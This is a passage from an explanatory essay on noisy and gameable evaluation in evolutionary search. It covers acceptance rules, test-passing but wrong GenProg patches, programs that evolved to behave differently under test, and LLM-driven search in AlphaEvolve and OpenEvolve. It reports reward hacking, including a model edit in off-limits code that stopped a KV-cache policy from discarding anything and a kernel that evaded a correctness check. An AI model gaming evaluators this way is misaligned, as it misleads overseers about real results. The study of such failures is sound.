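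They prove that a few more offspring can solve the problem. On OneMax, a (1+λ) algorithm tolerates any constant q if λ is at least a large enough multiple of ln n. With λ of order log n, it needs on the order of n log n evaluations, as the (1+1) algorithm does without noise. The result also holds for the (1,λ) version.

At q = 1, the computer misreads at least one bit in 63% of evaluations. About 13.5% (e⁻²) of offspring are both exact copies and read correctly. One such offspring is usually enough to outscore the damaged ones, and with 48 offspring, the chance of having none falls below one in a thousand. At the usual mutation rate, when an offspring appears to have gained a bit, mutation and misreading are about equally likely to be the cause, so roughly half of the apparent gains are real. The false ones slow the search only by a constant factor.

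Keeping more parents can also help. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (2026) reports simulations in which strong noise slowed the progress of small populations by several orders of magnitude. The loss shrank quickly as population size increased, and the best population size was larger with more noise.

### Stored scores and lock-in

An algorithm can also reuse the parent's first score without ever retesting it. Elitist selection then keeps whichever candidate has the best recorded score, so a mediocre candidate with a lucky score can block better ones. Antipov and colleagues give this as their reason for re-evaluating. They cite an ant-colony algorithm that essentially could not solve shortest-path problems with random travel times until it re-evaluated its solutions.

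Antipov and Doerr (2025), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, found the opposite on LeadingOnes, where the score is the number of ones before the first zero. With re-evaluation, the (1+1) algorithm needs more than polynomial time once q exceeds the order of (log n)/n². With stored scores, it needs on the order of n² steps even when q is a constant, the same order as without noise.

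Suppose a string has a zero at position 41 and otherwise only ones up to position 50, so its true score is 40. If the computer misreads position 41 as a one, it records a score of 50. A copy in which mutation changes position 41 to a one also scores 50, and the algorithm accepts it. The search can therefore match the mistaken score with a single flip. Until it does, the algorithm rejects damaged copies because they score below the recorded 50.

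Re-evaluating the parent in every generation gives noise repeated chances to lower its score. If the computer misreads the parent's fifth bit, the parent's score drops to 4, and the algorithm accepts almost any offspring, including one that has lost its tenth bit. Near the optimum, bad offspring are much more common than good ones, so scoring the parent too low is more dangerous than scoring it too high.

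In Antipov and Doerr's experiments, storing the parent's score instead of re-evaluating it made a large difference at q = 1, which is more noise than their proof allows. With 512 bits and a limit of 100n² steps, the re-evaluating version's best string had on average less than 10% of the maximum score, while the version that stored scores found the optimum in all 128 runs. At 256 bits, one of the 128 runs with stored scores needed 1.4 times the limit because its parent's stored score counted three wrong bits as correct. Storing the score also halves the number of evaluations per step.

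The result depends on whether mutation can reach the recorded score. An instruction that truly solves half of all tasks might solve 12 out of 16 (75%) in a lucky test, and perhaps no rewrite of it truly solves 75%. The search can then stop permanently, which is called lock-in.

Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, compared stored and fresh scores in a search where Claude Haiku 5.5 rewrote a short program for packing items into bins. Each comparison used a random batch of packing problems, and true quality was the average score on all 200 problems. With stored scores and batches of one, the recorded score exceeded true quality by 0.015, three times the difference in true quality between batches of one and batches of 64. In the second half of these runs, the search accepted no changes, compared with an average of 7.8 per run with fresh scores.

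Despite this, the two methods ended with almost equally good programs at batch sizes of one and four. The method using fresh scores was ahead by 0.0014 at a batch size of 16, which could be chance, and by 0.0007 at 64. Part of that advantage may come from pairing, since only the fresh comparison tested parent and child on the same problems.

Hu and Tang found signs that lock-in can protect a search. Their usual loop reused one selection set, so an instruction that scored well by luck kept that score. On TREC, they also tried drawing a new set of 64 tasks for every generation. Over three runs, the loop with new sets accepted 33 changes, of which 39% were harmful, while the usual loop accepted 16, of which 25% were harmful. The average final gain was 14.4 points with new sets and 21.3 with the usual loop. With so few changes, the difference in harmful shares could easily be chance. The runs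 with new sets also had fewer valid candidates per generation, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Lock-in should also block some real improvements, but it is unclear how many. By generations 11 to 20, only 1.7% of new instructions scored above the current one on the reused set, down from 61% in the first generation. The share that improved held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points also fell, from 32% to 2.3%. Another 14% of the later instructions appeared to improve it by less, but 600 held-out tasks are too few to confirm gains that small.

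### Noise as a temperature

With fresh scores, selection behaves much like the Metropolis algorithm, since the chance of accepting a worse child falls smoothly with how much worse it is. Noise acts as the temperature. Li works out where such a search should settle.

Suppose first that there is no selection and the search accepts every mutation. Candidates of each quality f then appear with some long-run frequency. Under suitable assumptions, selection with noisy scores multiplies that frequency by a factor proportional to e^(βf), where β is the inverse temperature. If the computer scores parent and child on the same m tasks, then

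β ≈ 1.6 · √m / τ

where τ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between their scores. Quadrupling the number of tasks doubles β. If quality without selection would follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, the average quality with selection settles at

μ₀ + βσ₀²

For the earlier pair of variants that differ on 10% of tasks, τ is about 0.32, so 100 tasks give a β of about 50. If σ₀ is 5 percentage points, the search settles 12.6 points above the level that mutation would reach without selection. With 25 tasks, the advantage is only 6.3 points. A search that starts above the level where it settles will decline towards it, even though every accepted change scored as an improvement.

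The theory assumes that changes are small and that, in the long run, mutation moves between any two candidates equally often in each direction. Language models may not edit that way, so Li tested the predictions. The main experiments used bin packing and route planning, with Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposing the changes. For each setting, Li first let the model make changes without selection, then computed the level the search should reach and recorded the prediction before running the search.

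Larger batches led to better programs in six of seven settings, as almost any theory of noisy selection would predict. However, the size of the gains differed from the predictions. On bin packing, searches that edited the parent achieved 62 to 88% of the predicted gain after 150 steps, and searches that wrote new programs achieved 109 to 119%. In a second domain, evolving prompts for a counting task, searches did better than predicted in both settings. The formula for β is therefore useful for judging how much a larger batch sharpens selection, but not for forecasting final quality.

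Li observed searches losing quality when they started from a good program. That program scored 0.9559, while the simple packing rule from which the other runs began scored 0.9430. After 300 steps of small edits with batches of 4 or 16, average quality had fallen to between 0.9505 and 0.9519, a loss of 31 to 42% of the good program's lead over the simple rule. The searches also ended below the predicted level, so noise at the assumed temperature does not fully explain the loss.

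An earlier search had selected that program, so Li tested whether its origin mattered. Li took twelve programs of nearly equal true quality, six from searches and six from runs without selection, and continued from each. Over steps 100 to 150, the programs from searches had lost 0.0019 on average and the others 0.0003. A gap remained after 300 steps, but it was small enough that leaving out a single program could make it statistically uncertain.

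### Acceptance rules and their costs

More testing is the most direct way to avoid accepting harmful changes, but halving the noise takes four times as many tasks. To cut the worse child's chance of winning from 39% to 5%, the computer needs about 3,400 tasks per candidate instead of 100. If it tests parent and child on the same tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, about 680 per candidate are enough.

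McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per candidate, or removing the randomness from the models' answers. Averaging repeated runs on the same 25 problems reduces the noise from the models' answers but not from the choice of problems. Removing the randomness also changes what the score measures. In McAndrews's one search with the randomness off, the winner had the lowest validated average of the three champions, 89.8 problems, but the validation was run with the randomness on.

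Averaging can be inefficient if a few evaluations are badly wrong. According to Antipov and colleagues, proofs that the (1+1) algorithm can overcome noise by averaging often require more than n³ samples per string. Taking the median instead reduces this to the order of log n when the noise is not too strong, because a few extreme scores hardly affect the median.

A margin requires no extra tests. Suppose that the child must lead by more than 10 points on 100 separate tasks. A child that is truly 2 points worse then passes about 4.5% of the time instead of 39%, but one that is 2 points better passes only 13% of the time instead of 61%. Hu and Tang derive the best margin for a single decision with independent noise:

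margin = −μ · e² / s²

where μ is the average true effect of a proposed change, s is the standard deviation of those effects and e is that of the noise. If μ is −5 points and s and e are both 5, the margin is 5 points. With four times as many tasks, it falls to 1.25. The plain keep-if-better rule is best only when the average change is neutral.

Statistical tests base the required margin on the evidence. McNemar's test counts only the tasks on which the two candidates differ and checks whether chance could plausibly explain the child's lead. At the usual 5% level, five wins and no losses are enough to accept the child. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a version that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half its money on the child at each task where the two differ. A win multiplies the total by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts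 the child if the total reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins.

If the child is no better than the parent, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit applies to each candidate separately, so testing 200 useless candidates could lead to up to ten wrong acceptances on average.

ZayxShawn tested the betting rule against the keep-if-better rule on small Qwen models that solved mathematics problems. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a damaging instruction, and removing it raised accuracy by more than 50 points. The keep-if-better rule accepted about three changes per run, of which 10 to 33% were harmful. The betting rule accepted only the removal and used about 18% fewer evaluations. When no real improvement was available, the betting rule accepted almost no changes, while keep-if-better accepted 13 to 21 per run and lowered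 the most fragile model's accuracy by 4.9 points.

Hu and Tang obtained less encouraging results when they compared several other rules over whole runs. Under select-then-confirm, the loop chooses a candidate on half of the tasks and accepts it only if it also beats the current instruction on the other half. The calibrated rule estimates each candidate's true gain from its measured gain and a pilot study of typical changes. The table combines their results for four pairings of model and task, with eight runs each. A change counts as harmful if it lowered held-out accuracy.

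| Rule | Selection tasks | Accepted changes | Harmful share | Average true gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 16 | 69 | 28% | 7.2 |
| Select-then-confirm | 16 | 31 | 16% | 5.6 |
| Calibrated rule | 16 | 50 | 30% | 5.0 |
| McNemar's test | 16 | 3 | 0% | 2.0 |
| Keep if better | 64 | 111 | 31% | 9.3 |
| Select-then-confirm | 64 | 60 | 27% | 8.6 |
| Calibrated rule | 64 | 82 | 30% | 8.1 |
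| McNemar's test | 64 | 28 | 18% | 7.7 |
| Keep if better | 256 | 150 | 33% | 11.8 |

McNemar's test with 16 tasks accepted no harmful changes, but it accepted only three changes in 32 runs and missed most of the available gain. With the same number of tasks, select-then-confirm roughly halved the share of accepted changes that were harmful. Its average gain was lower than that of keep-if-better, but the difference could be due to chance.

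Larger selection sets did not reduce the share of accepted changes that were harmful, but they made large losses less common. With 16 tasks, 19% of accepted changes lowered accuracy by at least 1.8 points, compared with 11% with 256 tasks. Average gains also rose, mostly because of TREC, but evaluating each change took 16 times as many tasks.

The two studies differ partly because the available improvements differed in size. ZayxShawn's experiment had one very large improvement, which even a strict test detects easily. On TREC, Hu and Tang's Qwen2.5 loops made about half of their progress after the first generation, through smaller changes that a strict test often rejects. Reusing the tasks also invalidates the tests' guarantees.

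For single decisions on 16 fresh tasks, the calibrated rule was clearly better than keep-if-better. The average decision raised true accuracy by 0.28 points under the calibrated rule and lowered it by 0.47 points under keep-if-better. The advantage disappeared over whole runs, possibly because lock-in was already making keep-if-better less likely to accept new variants.

A programmer can also save most of the testing for the end. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) describes a method that scores candidates cheaply during the search, then retests all the valid ones in rounds, spending an increasing share of the budget on the strongest. This helps pick the best candidate the search found, but it cannot recover an improvement the search missed because it followed a candidate with a lucky score. The method saves money by including the search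 scores in the final average, so some of the original luck remains.

Tasks that the loop never uses for selection give an unbiased estimate of the gain. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 such tasks. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 selection tasks, and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still nearly as large as the average true gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred tasks.

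## Evolved programs: faults the tests do not measure

Retesting and held-out tasks give a better estimate of a candidate's true score, but they cannot reveal a fault that no task tests. An evolved program's score is usually the number of tests it passes, so a mutation that breaks an untested feature is neutral and spreads or disappears by genetic drift.

### How often a mutation passes the tests

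*Software mutational robustness* (2013) tested many programmers' expectation that almost any random change will break a program. Schulte, Fry and colleagues used 22 programs, ranging from short sorting routines to a web server and an audio encoder with 59,000 lines of code. They deleted a random statement, copied one to another place or swapped two, and made at least 200 variants of each program with each kind of change. They mutated only code that the tests run, because changes elsewhere would pass automatically.

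On average, 36.8% of the variants still passed every test. Weak tests explain part of this. The figure was 44% for the large programs, whose tests ran only about 38% of the code, and 27% for the sorting routines, where ten tests ran every instruction. For bubble sort, one of those routines, the researchers also tried a check that required only that the program compile and run without crashing, and about 85% of variants passed. More than half of the mutations therefore produced a program that ran normally but sorted incorrectly, and a search that used only this check would have treated them as neutral.

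Many neutral mutations are harmless. Quicksort, a sorting method, splits a list around a chosen value, then sorts the lower part followed by the upper part. Sorting the upper part first doesn't change the result. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand and found that all sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten made inconsequential changes to internal variables and six did redundant work.

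Stricter tests could reject such variants, but that would not always be an improvement. Software engineers sometimes add tests until every variant that behaves differently from the original fails at least one. By Schulte and colleagues' count, that practice would reject 29 of the 35 bubble-sort variants, even though the specification allowed any spacing.

Neutral mutations can also help repair bugs later. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, then generated 5,000 neutral variants of each program without using any information about the bugs. For 12 of the 55 bugs, at least one variant passed a separate test that the original program failed because of the bug. Most of these variants changed code more than five lines away from the bug. Only 207 of the 55,000 variants counted as repairs, and each had to pass only one more test to count, so they may also have changed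 other behavior.

Renzullo, Weimer and Forrest (2023), in *Evolving Software*, combined neutral mutations in much larger numbers. They generated all 41,344 possible single mutations of a unit-conversion program of about 1,000 lines, and 36% were neutral. When they applied 190 random neutral mutations at once, half of the resulting programs still passed the tests. A single neutral mutation fixed a known crash 0.022% of the time, while a set of 271 fixed it 2.2% of the time.

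The same experiment suggests how much unmeasured damage a program could accumulate. If each neutral mutation had only a 1% chance of harming something untested, a program with 190 of them would have an 85% chance of at least one such fault. Renzullo and colleagues recognise this risk, so their system removes every mutation that a patch does not need to pass the tests. One of their patches came from a variant with 127 mutations and needed only one of them.

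### GenProg and its critics

GenProg, which repairs C programs, starts with a faulty program, a set of tests that it passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. It deletes, copies and rearranges statements, mostly in the code that the failing test runs. It writes no new statements, because its designers assumed that the program usually already contains the statements needed for a repair. Variants that pass more tests are more likely to become parents. The search stops when a variant passes every test, and GenProg then removes any edits that are not needed to pass the tests.

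Selection has little basis for preferring one candidate over another in GenProg's search. According to *Automated Program Repair*, a set of lecture slides about GenProg, some 99% of candidates have identical test results. Most of the bugs in GenProg's main evaluation came with a single failing test, so the original program scored only one point less than a complete repair. A rival system that replaced the evolutionary search with random search reportedly found patches faster. The tests therefore mainly filtered patches at the end of the search, and patch quality depended on which patches passed.

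In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that figure and found that 304 of them failed at least one of the tests they had supposedly passed. Faulty test scripts had hidden the failures. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, much like the minimal check for bubble sort. The script for the web language PHP was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that made PHP crash could count as a success.

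Only 5 of the remaining 110 patches were correct, and they covered 2 of the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting one piece of code or leaving a function early. Typically, the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so deleting the feature made that test pass without making any other test fail. Some patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Others removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

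These deletions were harmful by the purpose but beneficial by the score, so selection could spread them quickly through a population.

To find out how much the evolutionary search contributed, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove or skip code. Kali found test-passing patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Removing code is sometimes the correct repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a bug in PHP's string comparison that Kali fixed by removing the same condition that the developers removed.

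Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and additional tests that caught its wrong patches. GenProg then produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After the researchers added two more tests, it produced none. The better tests made selection reject the harmful patches, but GenProg's mutations did not supply good ones. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's edits could express only three of those patches.

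Better tests can help when GenProg is able to find a good patch. The lecture slides describe a small web server with a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. With five tests, none of which used POST normally, GenProg "repaired" the server by removing POST support. With a sixth test, it produced what the slides describe as a high-quality repair. But Qi and colleagues judged that GenProg had correctly repaired only two of the 11 bugs in its first two papers, and both bugs were in programs of fewer than 30 lines.

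### The developers' reply

GenProg's developers accepted part of this criticism. On the web page for their collection of bugs, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, they concede that some of the test suites are too weak to support strong claims about correctness, and they thank Qi and colleagues for studying the problem. They add that they had relied on tests written by the programs' own developers. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) titled an award lecture about the project *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*.

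In their retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues argue that critics now judge patches too strictly when they require them to behave the same as the developers' fix. Their example is a patch for the directory server openldap, which attackers could disable by sending requests with very large tags. GenProg fixed this by removing the loop that handled such tags, but the removal also limited tags to 127. The developers' fix had no such limit, but openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. This defence is fair, but it depends on a fact about openldap that a person had to look up. The patch would become a bug if someone later defined a tag above 127.

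GenProg's developers originally expected it to suggest patches to programmers, who could reject the bad ones. Le Goues and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which correct suggestions greatly improved people's chances of fixing a bug, while suggestions that only passed the tests reduced those chances by a smaller amount. They think an unreviewed patch that deletes a feature may still be acceptable when a security hole is severe and no operator is available.

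### Program repair since GenProg

Researchers now routinely report how many test-passing patches are correct, which they usually judge by comparing the patches with the developers' fixes. Renzullo and colleagues give figures for their system, MWRepair, and for two Java versions of GenProg on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. *BRIEF* (2026) reports results on Defects4J for RepairAgent, in which a language model investigates a bug and writes the patch. Brief is an add-on that first gives the model a repair plan.

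| System | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed but wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg, C programs | 18 | 2 | 16 | 11% |
| GenProg-A, Java | 30 | 2 | 28 | 7% |
| jGenProg, Java | 21 | 6 | 15 | 29% |
| MWRepair, Java | 54 | 16 | 38 | 30% |
| RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna | 74 | 59 | 15 | 80% |
| RepairAgent with GPT-6-Luna and Brief | 336 | 256 | 80 | 76% |

The studies differ in their settings and judges, so small differences between rows mean little, but the rise from at most 30% to about 80% is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Language models draw on knowledge of what code is normally for, whereas GenProg had only the tests. The last row also has the most wrong patches. With Brief, the system produced over four times as many correct patches and over five times as many wrong ones that passed the tests.

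Error rates are lower on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users reported in real Python projects. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes stronger tests for the same problems and a manual review of 100 patches that passed the old tests but failed the new ones. Of the reviewed patches, 47% had faulty logic and 35% handled the main case but missed others.

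For 53 of the 500 problems, the new tests were too strict. They required details specific to the reference solution and could therefore reject a valid alternative, much as such tests would have rejected correct versions of bubble sort.

Language models can also fit a patch to the one failure that a test exposes. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a charting library in which copying an empty data series caused an error. Claude's patch added a special case for empty series and passed the tests, but still did not copy series the way the developers intended.

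### Cases from digital evolution

The collection by Lehman and colleagues includes several faults that selection favoured. In one GenProg trial, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched files containing the correct answers. One variant deleted those files, and the scoring program then gave it and the rest of the population perfect scores.

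Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment had a similar fault in its physics simulation. He evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier, and scored programs higher for putting less stress on the plane and pilot. Programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulation therefore recorded no stress for a landing that would have been disastrous.

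In another case, programs behaved differently during a test. Charles Ofria was studying robustness to mutation in a population of self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from copying themselves any faster. Like Covert's filter, his system tested each mutated program separately, but it removed those that copied themselves faster than their parents. Copying speeds in the main population stayed level for a while, then rose anyway.

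Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs. Programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population. He changed the test to use the same random inputs as the main population. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from faster copying afterwards. The problem ended only when Ofria tracked copying speeds in the main population itself and removed any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

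Ofria's first test was accurate for the inputs it used, but selection favoured programs that behaved differently on other inputs, so the test became less informative the longer he relied on it. In all of these experiments, people found the fault because a result looked suspiciously good or because they examined the evolved programs. A fault that raised the score only slightly would have attracted less attention.

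### Decaying functions and growing code

GenProg often removed a feature in a single step, but an untested function can also decay gradually. Suppose that such a function takes up 5% of a program, that mutations are spread evenly and that 37% of mutations in the tested code pass, as in Schulte and colleagues' average. Every mutation in the untested function passes. Its share of the accepted mutations is therefore

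0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.37) ≈ 12%

or about two and a half times its share of the code. By rejecting harmful changes elsewhere, selection concentrates the accepted ones in the part of the program that no test protects.

If 63% of the mutations in that function would have failed a proper test, each accepted change has about an 8% chance of breaking it. Unless a later mutation repairs it, the function has a slightly less than even chance of still working after nine accepted changes and less than a 2% chance after fifty. If a test used the function, selection would reject most of these harmful mutations. If a programmer then dropped that test to save time, harmful mutations would start to accumulate again.

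Evolved programs also tend to accumulate code that does nothing useful, which researchers call bloat. Schulte and colleagues observed this in a sorting program of 175 machine instructions. They mutated it repeatedly, kept only variants that passed every test, and continued until each surviving program was 250 mutations from the original. The programs grew longer on average, even though extra length did not improve their scores.

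Useless code can spread because it protects a program's descendants from mutation. Suppose a program has 100 instructions and changing any of them is fatal. If it had 100 more instructions that were useless, a random change would hit one of those half the time and do no harm. The longer program has the same score but leaves more working offspring. This is another case of survival of the flattest. In Schulte and colleagues' experiment, the share of mutations that were neutral rose as the programs grew. It still rose slightly when the researchers rejected any variant longer than the original, so added length was not the only source of protection.

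Bloat makes programs slower and harder to understand. A programmer can limit it by including length or running time in the score, or by removing unnecessary edits at the end, as GenProg and MWRepair do. Removing unnecessary edits also undoes most of the neutral damage from a long search. It does not remove GenProg's harmful deletions, because those edits make the failing test pass.

### When to evolve software

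After GenProg appeared, one sceptic argued that evolution is acceptable for software components that people can treat as a black box and check from outside, such as the valve timings of a car engine or the buffer size of a video player. The sceptic considered it unsuitable for logic that programmers must understand and maintain, such as the core of a compiler.

GenProg's record on large C programs supports the view that selection needs a complete outside check to reject harmful mutations reliably. Nobody had such a check for gzip, libtiff or PHP, and most of the patches that passed the available tests were wrong. A complete check is easy to write for a sorting program, but in the trial that produced empty lists, the researchers checked only the order of the output and not its contents, so the empty lists passed.

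Feldt's search for an aircraft brake controller exploited an error in the simulation that measured how smoothly the plane stopped. So even when a result is easy to measure, someone should confirm it by a method the search did not use, such as a second simulator or a physical trial. The engineers who evolved the jet nozzle in Berlin had less need for this check because they tested real nozzles.

Checking from outside also gives weaker assurance when someone may attack the program. Tests on a large sample of ordinary inputs can show that an engine setting or a video buffer works well on average, but an attacker looks for an input the sample missed, like the oversized image values that libtiff's deleted check was meant to catch. Evolution is safer when a computer can verify an answer completely, as with a puzzle whose solution is hard to find but easy to check. A machine-checked proof can give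 the same certainty about a whole program, but only for properties someone has written down.

The part of the rule about maintenance is harder to test. Qi and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which people maintained GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones and with less effort. They attribute this to most of the patches simply deleting something, and they note that the study does not show whether any participant noticed that the patches were wrong. Patches from language models are often easy to read too, but a reviewer cannot judge one without knowing what the program is supposed to do, including details as specific as how many tags openldap defines.

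## Language models as the source of mutations

The language models that write repair patches can also supply the mutations for a much longer search. Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a model to evolve single functions and beat the best known results on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points a grid can hold with no three on a line. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, which can evolve whole codebases. OpenEvolve, an unofficial open-source version, lets outside researchers run and study the same kind of search.

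### How the loop works

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluation function that scores any candidate, according to Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*. The starting program is usually a naive solution, and AlphaEvolve cannot change the evaluation function. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve share:

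1. The system picks a parent from a database of earlier programs, favouring high scores.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent's code, the problem description and a request for improvements.
3. The language model replies with an edit to the code, which is the mutation.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program and its score in the database, where the program can become a parent.

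A search repeats these steps hundreds or thousands of times. Both systems divide the programs among separate populations, or islands, to stop one early success from taking over. Ishibashi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with five islands of up to five programs each. The parent came from the top-scoring fifth of programs 70% of the time and from the rest 30% of the time. After every 50 new programs, each island copied its best programs to its neighbours.

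AlphaEvolve improved on matrix multiplication methods that had stood for more than 50 years. In May 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had since helped cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and found quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. On a power-grid problem, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution from 14% to over 88%. It also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips, and Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve in designing those chips.

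Google Cloud first offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025, and it became generally available in July 2026, according to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Google names the chemical company BASF and the software company JetBrains among its early users.

### How written edits differ from random ones

Random mutation changes code without regard to its purpose. A language model's edit usually follows the rules of the programming language and is meant to make a specific improvement, so fewer variants should fail to run. Many still do when the task is demanding. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 8,000 programs from scratch for each of two geometry problems. About 75% were valid on one problem and 20% on the other.

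A language model's edits also become less useful as the parent improves. In Hu and Tang's prompt searches, very few of the later instructions outscored the current one. Selection still has to reject most of what the model proposes late in a run.

A language model can make much larger changes than a random search. It can replace one algorithm with another in a single edit, without passing through half-finished versions that would fail every test. But it doesn't always do so. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model 17 measurements that a program could use, five of which were in the starting program. In five runs of 500 edits each, no evolved program used any of the three measurements behind the researchers' best design. The edits mostly dropped or reweighted measurements already in the program. Poudel and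 colleagues think a stronger model might have made the larger change.

Edits written by a language model can also exploit the evaluator in ways that GenProg's could not, because GenProg only rearranged existing statements. One mathematician told Bäuerle and colleagues that AlphaEvolve had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. AlphaEvolve had not altered the evaluation function, but an evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the candidate program supplies. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task.

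### An exploit in the parent pool

Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to evolve a policy for discarding most of a language model's KV cache, and their searches show what happens after an exploit appears. The cache stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, and for a long prompt it can take up as much memory as the model itself. The researchers scored each policy by the model's accuracy on a set of long-text tasks after the policy had run.

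Each policy rates the tokens and keeps the k with the highest ratings. Suppose five tokens are rated 3, 9, 1, 7 and 4, and k is 2. A standard library function puts their positions in an order such as 3, 1, 5, 4, 2, with the two highest-rated tokens last. A short piece of code then takes the last two positions, 4 and 2.

In two of four runs, an edit deleted that short piece of code, and the policy then returned all the positions without discarding any. The evaluator didn't count the returned positions, so it gave the policy full credit for the accuracy of a model with its whole cache. The programs from both runs scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 without any compression. When the researchers restored the missing code and required the policies to discard 88% of the cache, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0. Their best genuine policy scored 84.6.

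The deletion was harmful, since the program was meant to save memory and no longer did, but it raised the score more than any real improvement could. It also required no insight into the evaluator, because a random deletion could have had the same effect.

Such a program quickly becomes the main source of new programs. On an island of five programs, the top fifth is a single program, so under the settings Ishibashi and colleagues used, an exploit with the highest score is the parent 70% of the time. If nine in ten edits leave the exploit intact and the island keeps its five highest-scoring programs, the exploit fills the island after about six more edits on average. Migration carries it to the neighbouring islands, where it again has the highest score.

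An exploit takes longer to fill a larger population, but the outcome can be similar. Oved and colleagues found one run in which the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, as did more than a third of all candidates. An exploit has to appear only once. If one edit in 1,000 produces it, a search that tries 1,500 edits has a 78% chance of finding it.

A later run by Poudel and colleagues lost a good program this way. They had marked the code that selects tokens as off-limits, with only the rating formula open to change. By edit 1,073, the best program combined the same three measurements as their best design and scored 90.7. At edit 1,264, the model made the same deletion in the off-limits code, the score rose to 95.6, and the search dropped the earlier line of programs. The off-limits markers were only comments in the file. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention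 them, and the software applied edits outside the permitted region.

The evaluator also tested promising programs on held-out questions, but the exploit scored 95.6 there too, because a policy that keeps everything works on any question. The researchers became suspicious because the score was so close to that of an uncompressed cache. They made the evaluator count the returned positions and treat a wrong number as invalid output, however accurate the answers. This rule completely blocks the exploit for any policy that must keep an exact number of tokens.

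### Tasks with and without output checks

Oved and colleagues ran each of three evolutionary systems 40 times on each of five tasks, then re-examined the best program from each run. Two of the tasks were mathematical. One was to pack circles into a square. The other was the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle. The evaluators for these two tasks checked the output themselves.

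| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program had the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning data transfers | A plan that misreported its own costs | 2 of 113 |
| Assigning work to AI servers | A system that served 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
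| Circle packing | No faulty output | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | No faulty output | 0 of 120 |

The scheduling evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that all of them appeared. Holland's sorting check has nearly the same gap, since a program can pass it by leaving out a number. A schedule that left out transactions scored about five times as high as the best result from independent sampling, and it disappeared once the researchers counted the transactions.

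Running a program again does not expose every fault. The data-transfer evaluator calculated costs from figures that the program itself supplied, so a second run gave the same false cost. Oved and colleagues found the error only by comparing those figures with the real network.

A similar failure became public in February 2025. The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an evolutionary system that wrote GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips, and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Within days, outside programmers found that one of these kernels was slower than the standard version. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and it withdrew the speedup claims.

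### Improving on the score but not on the purpose

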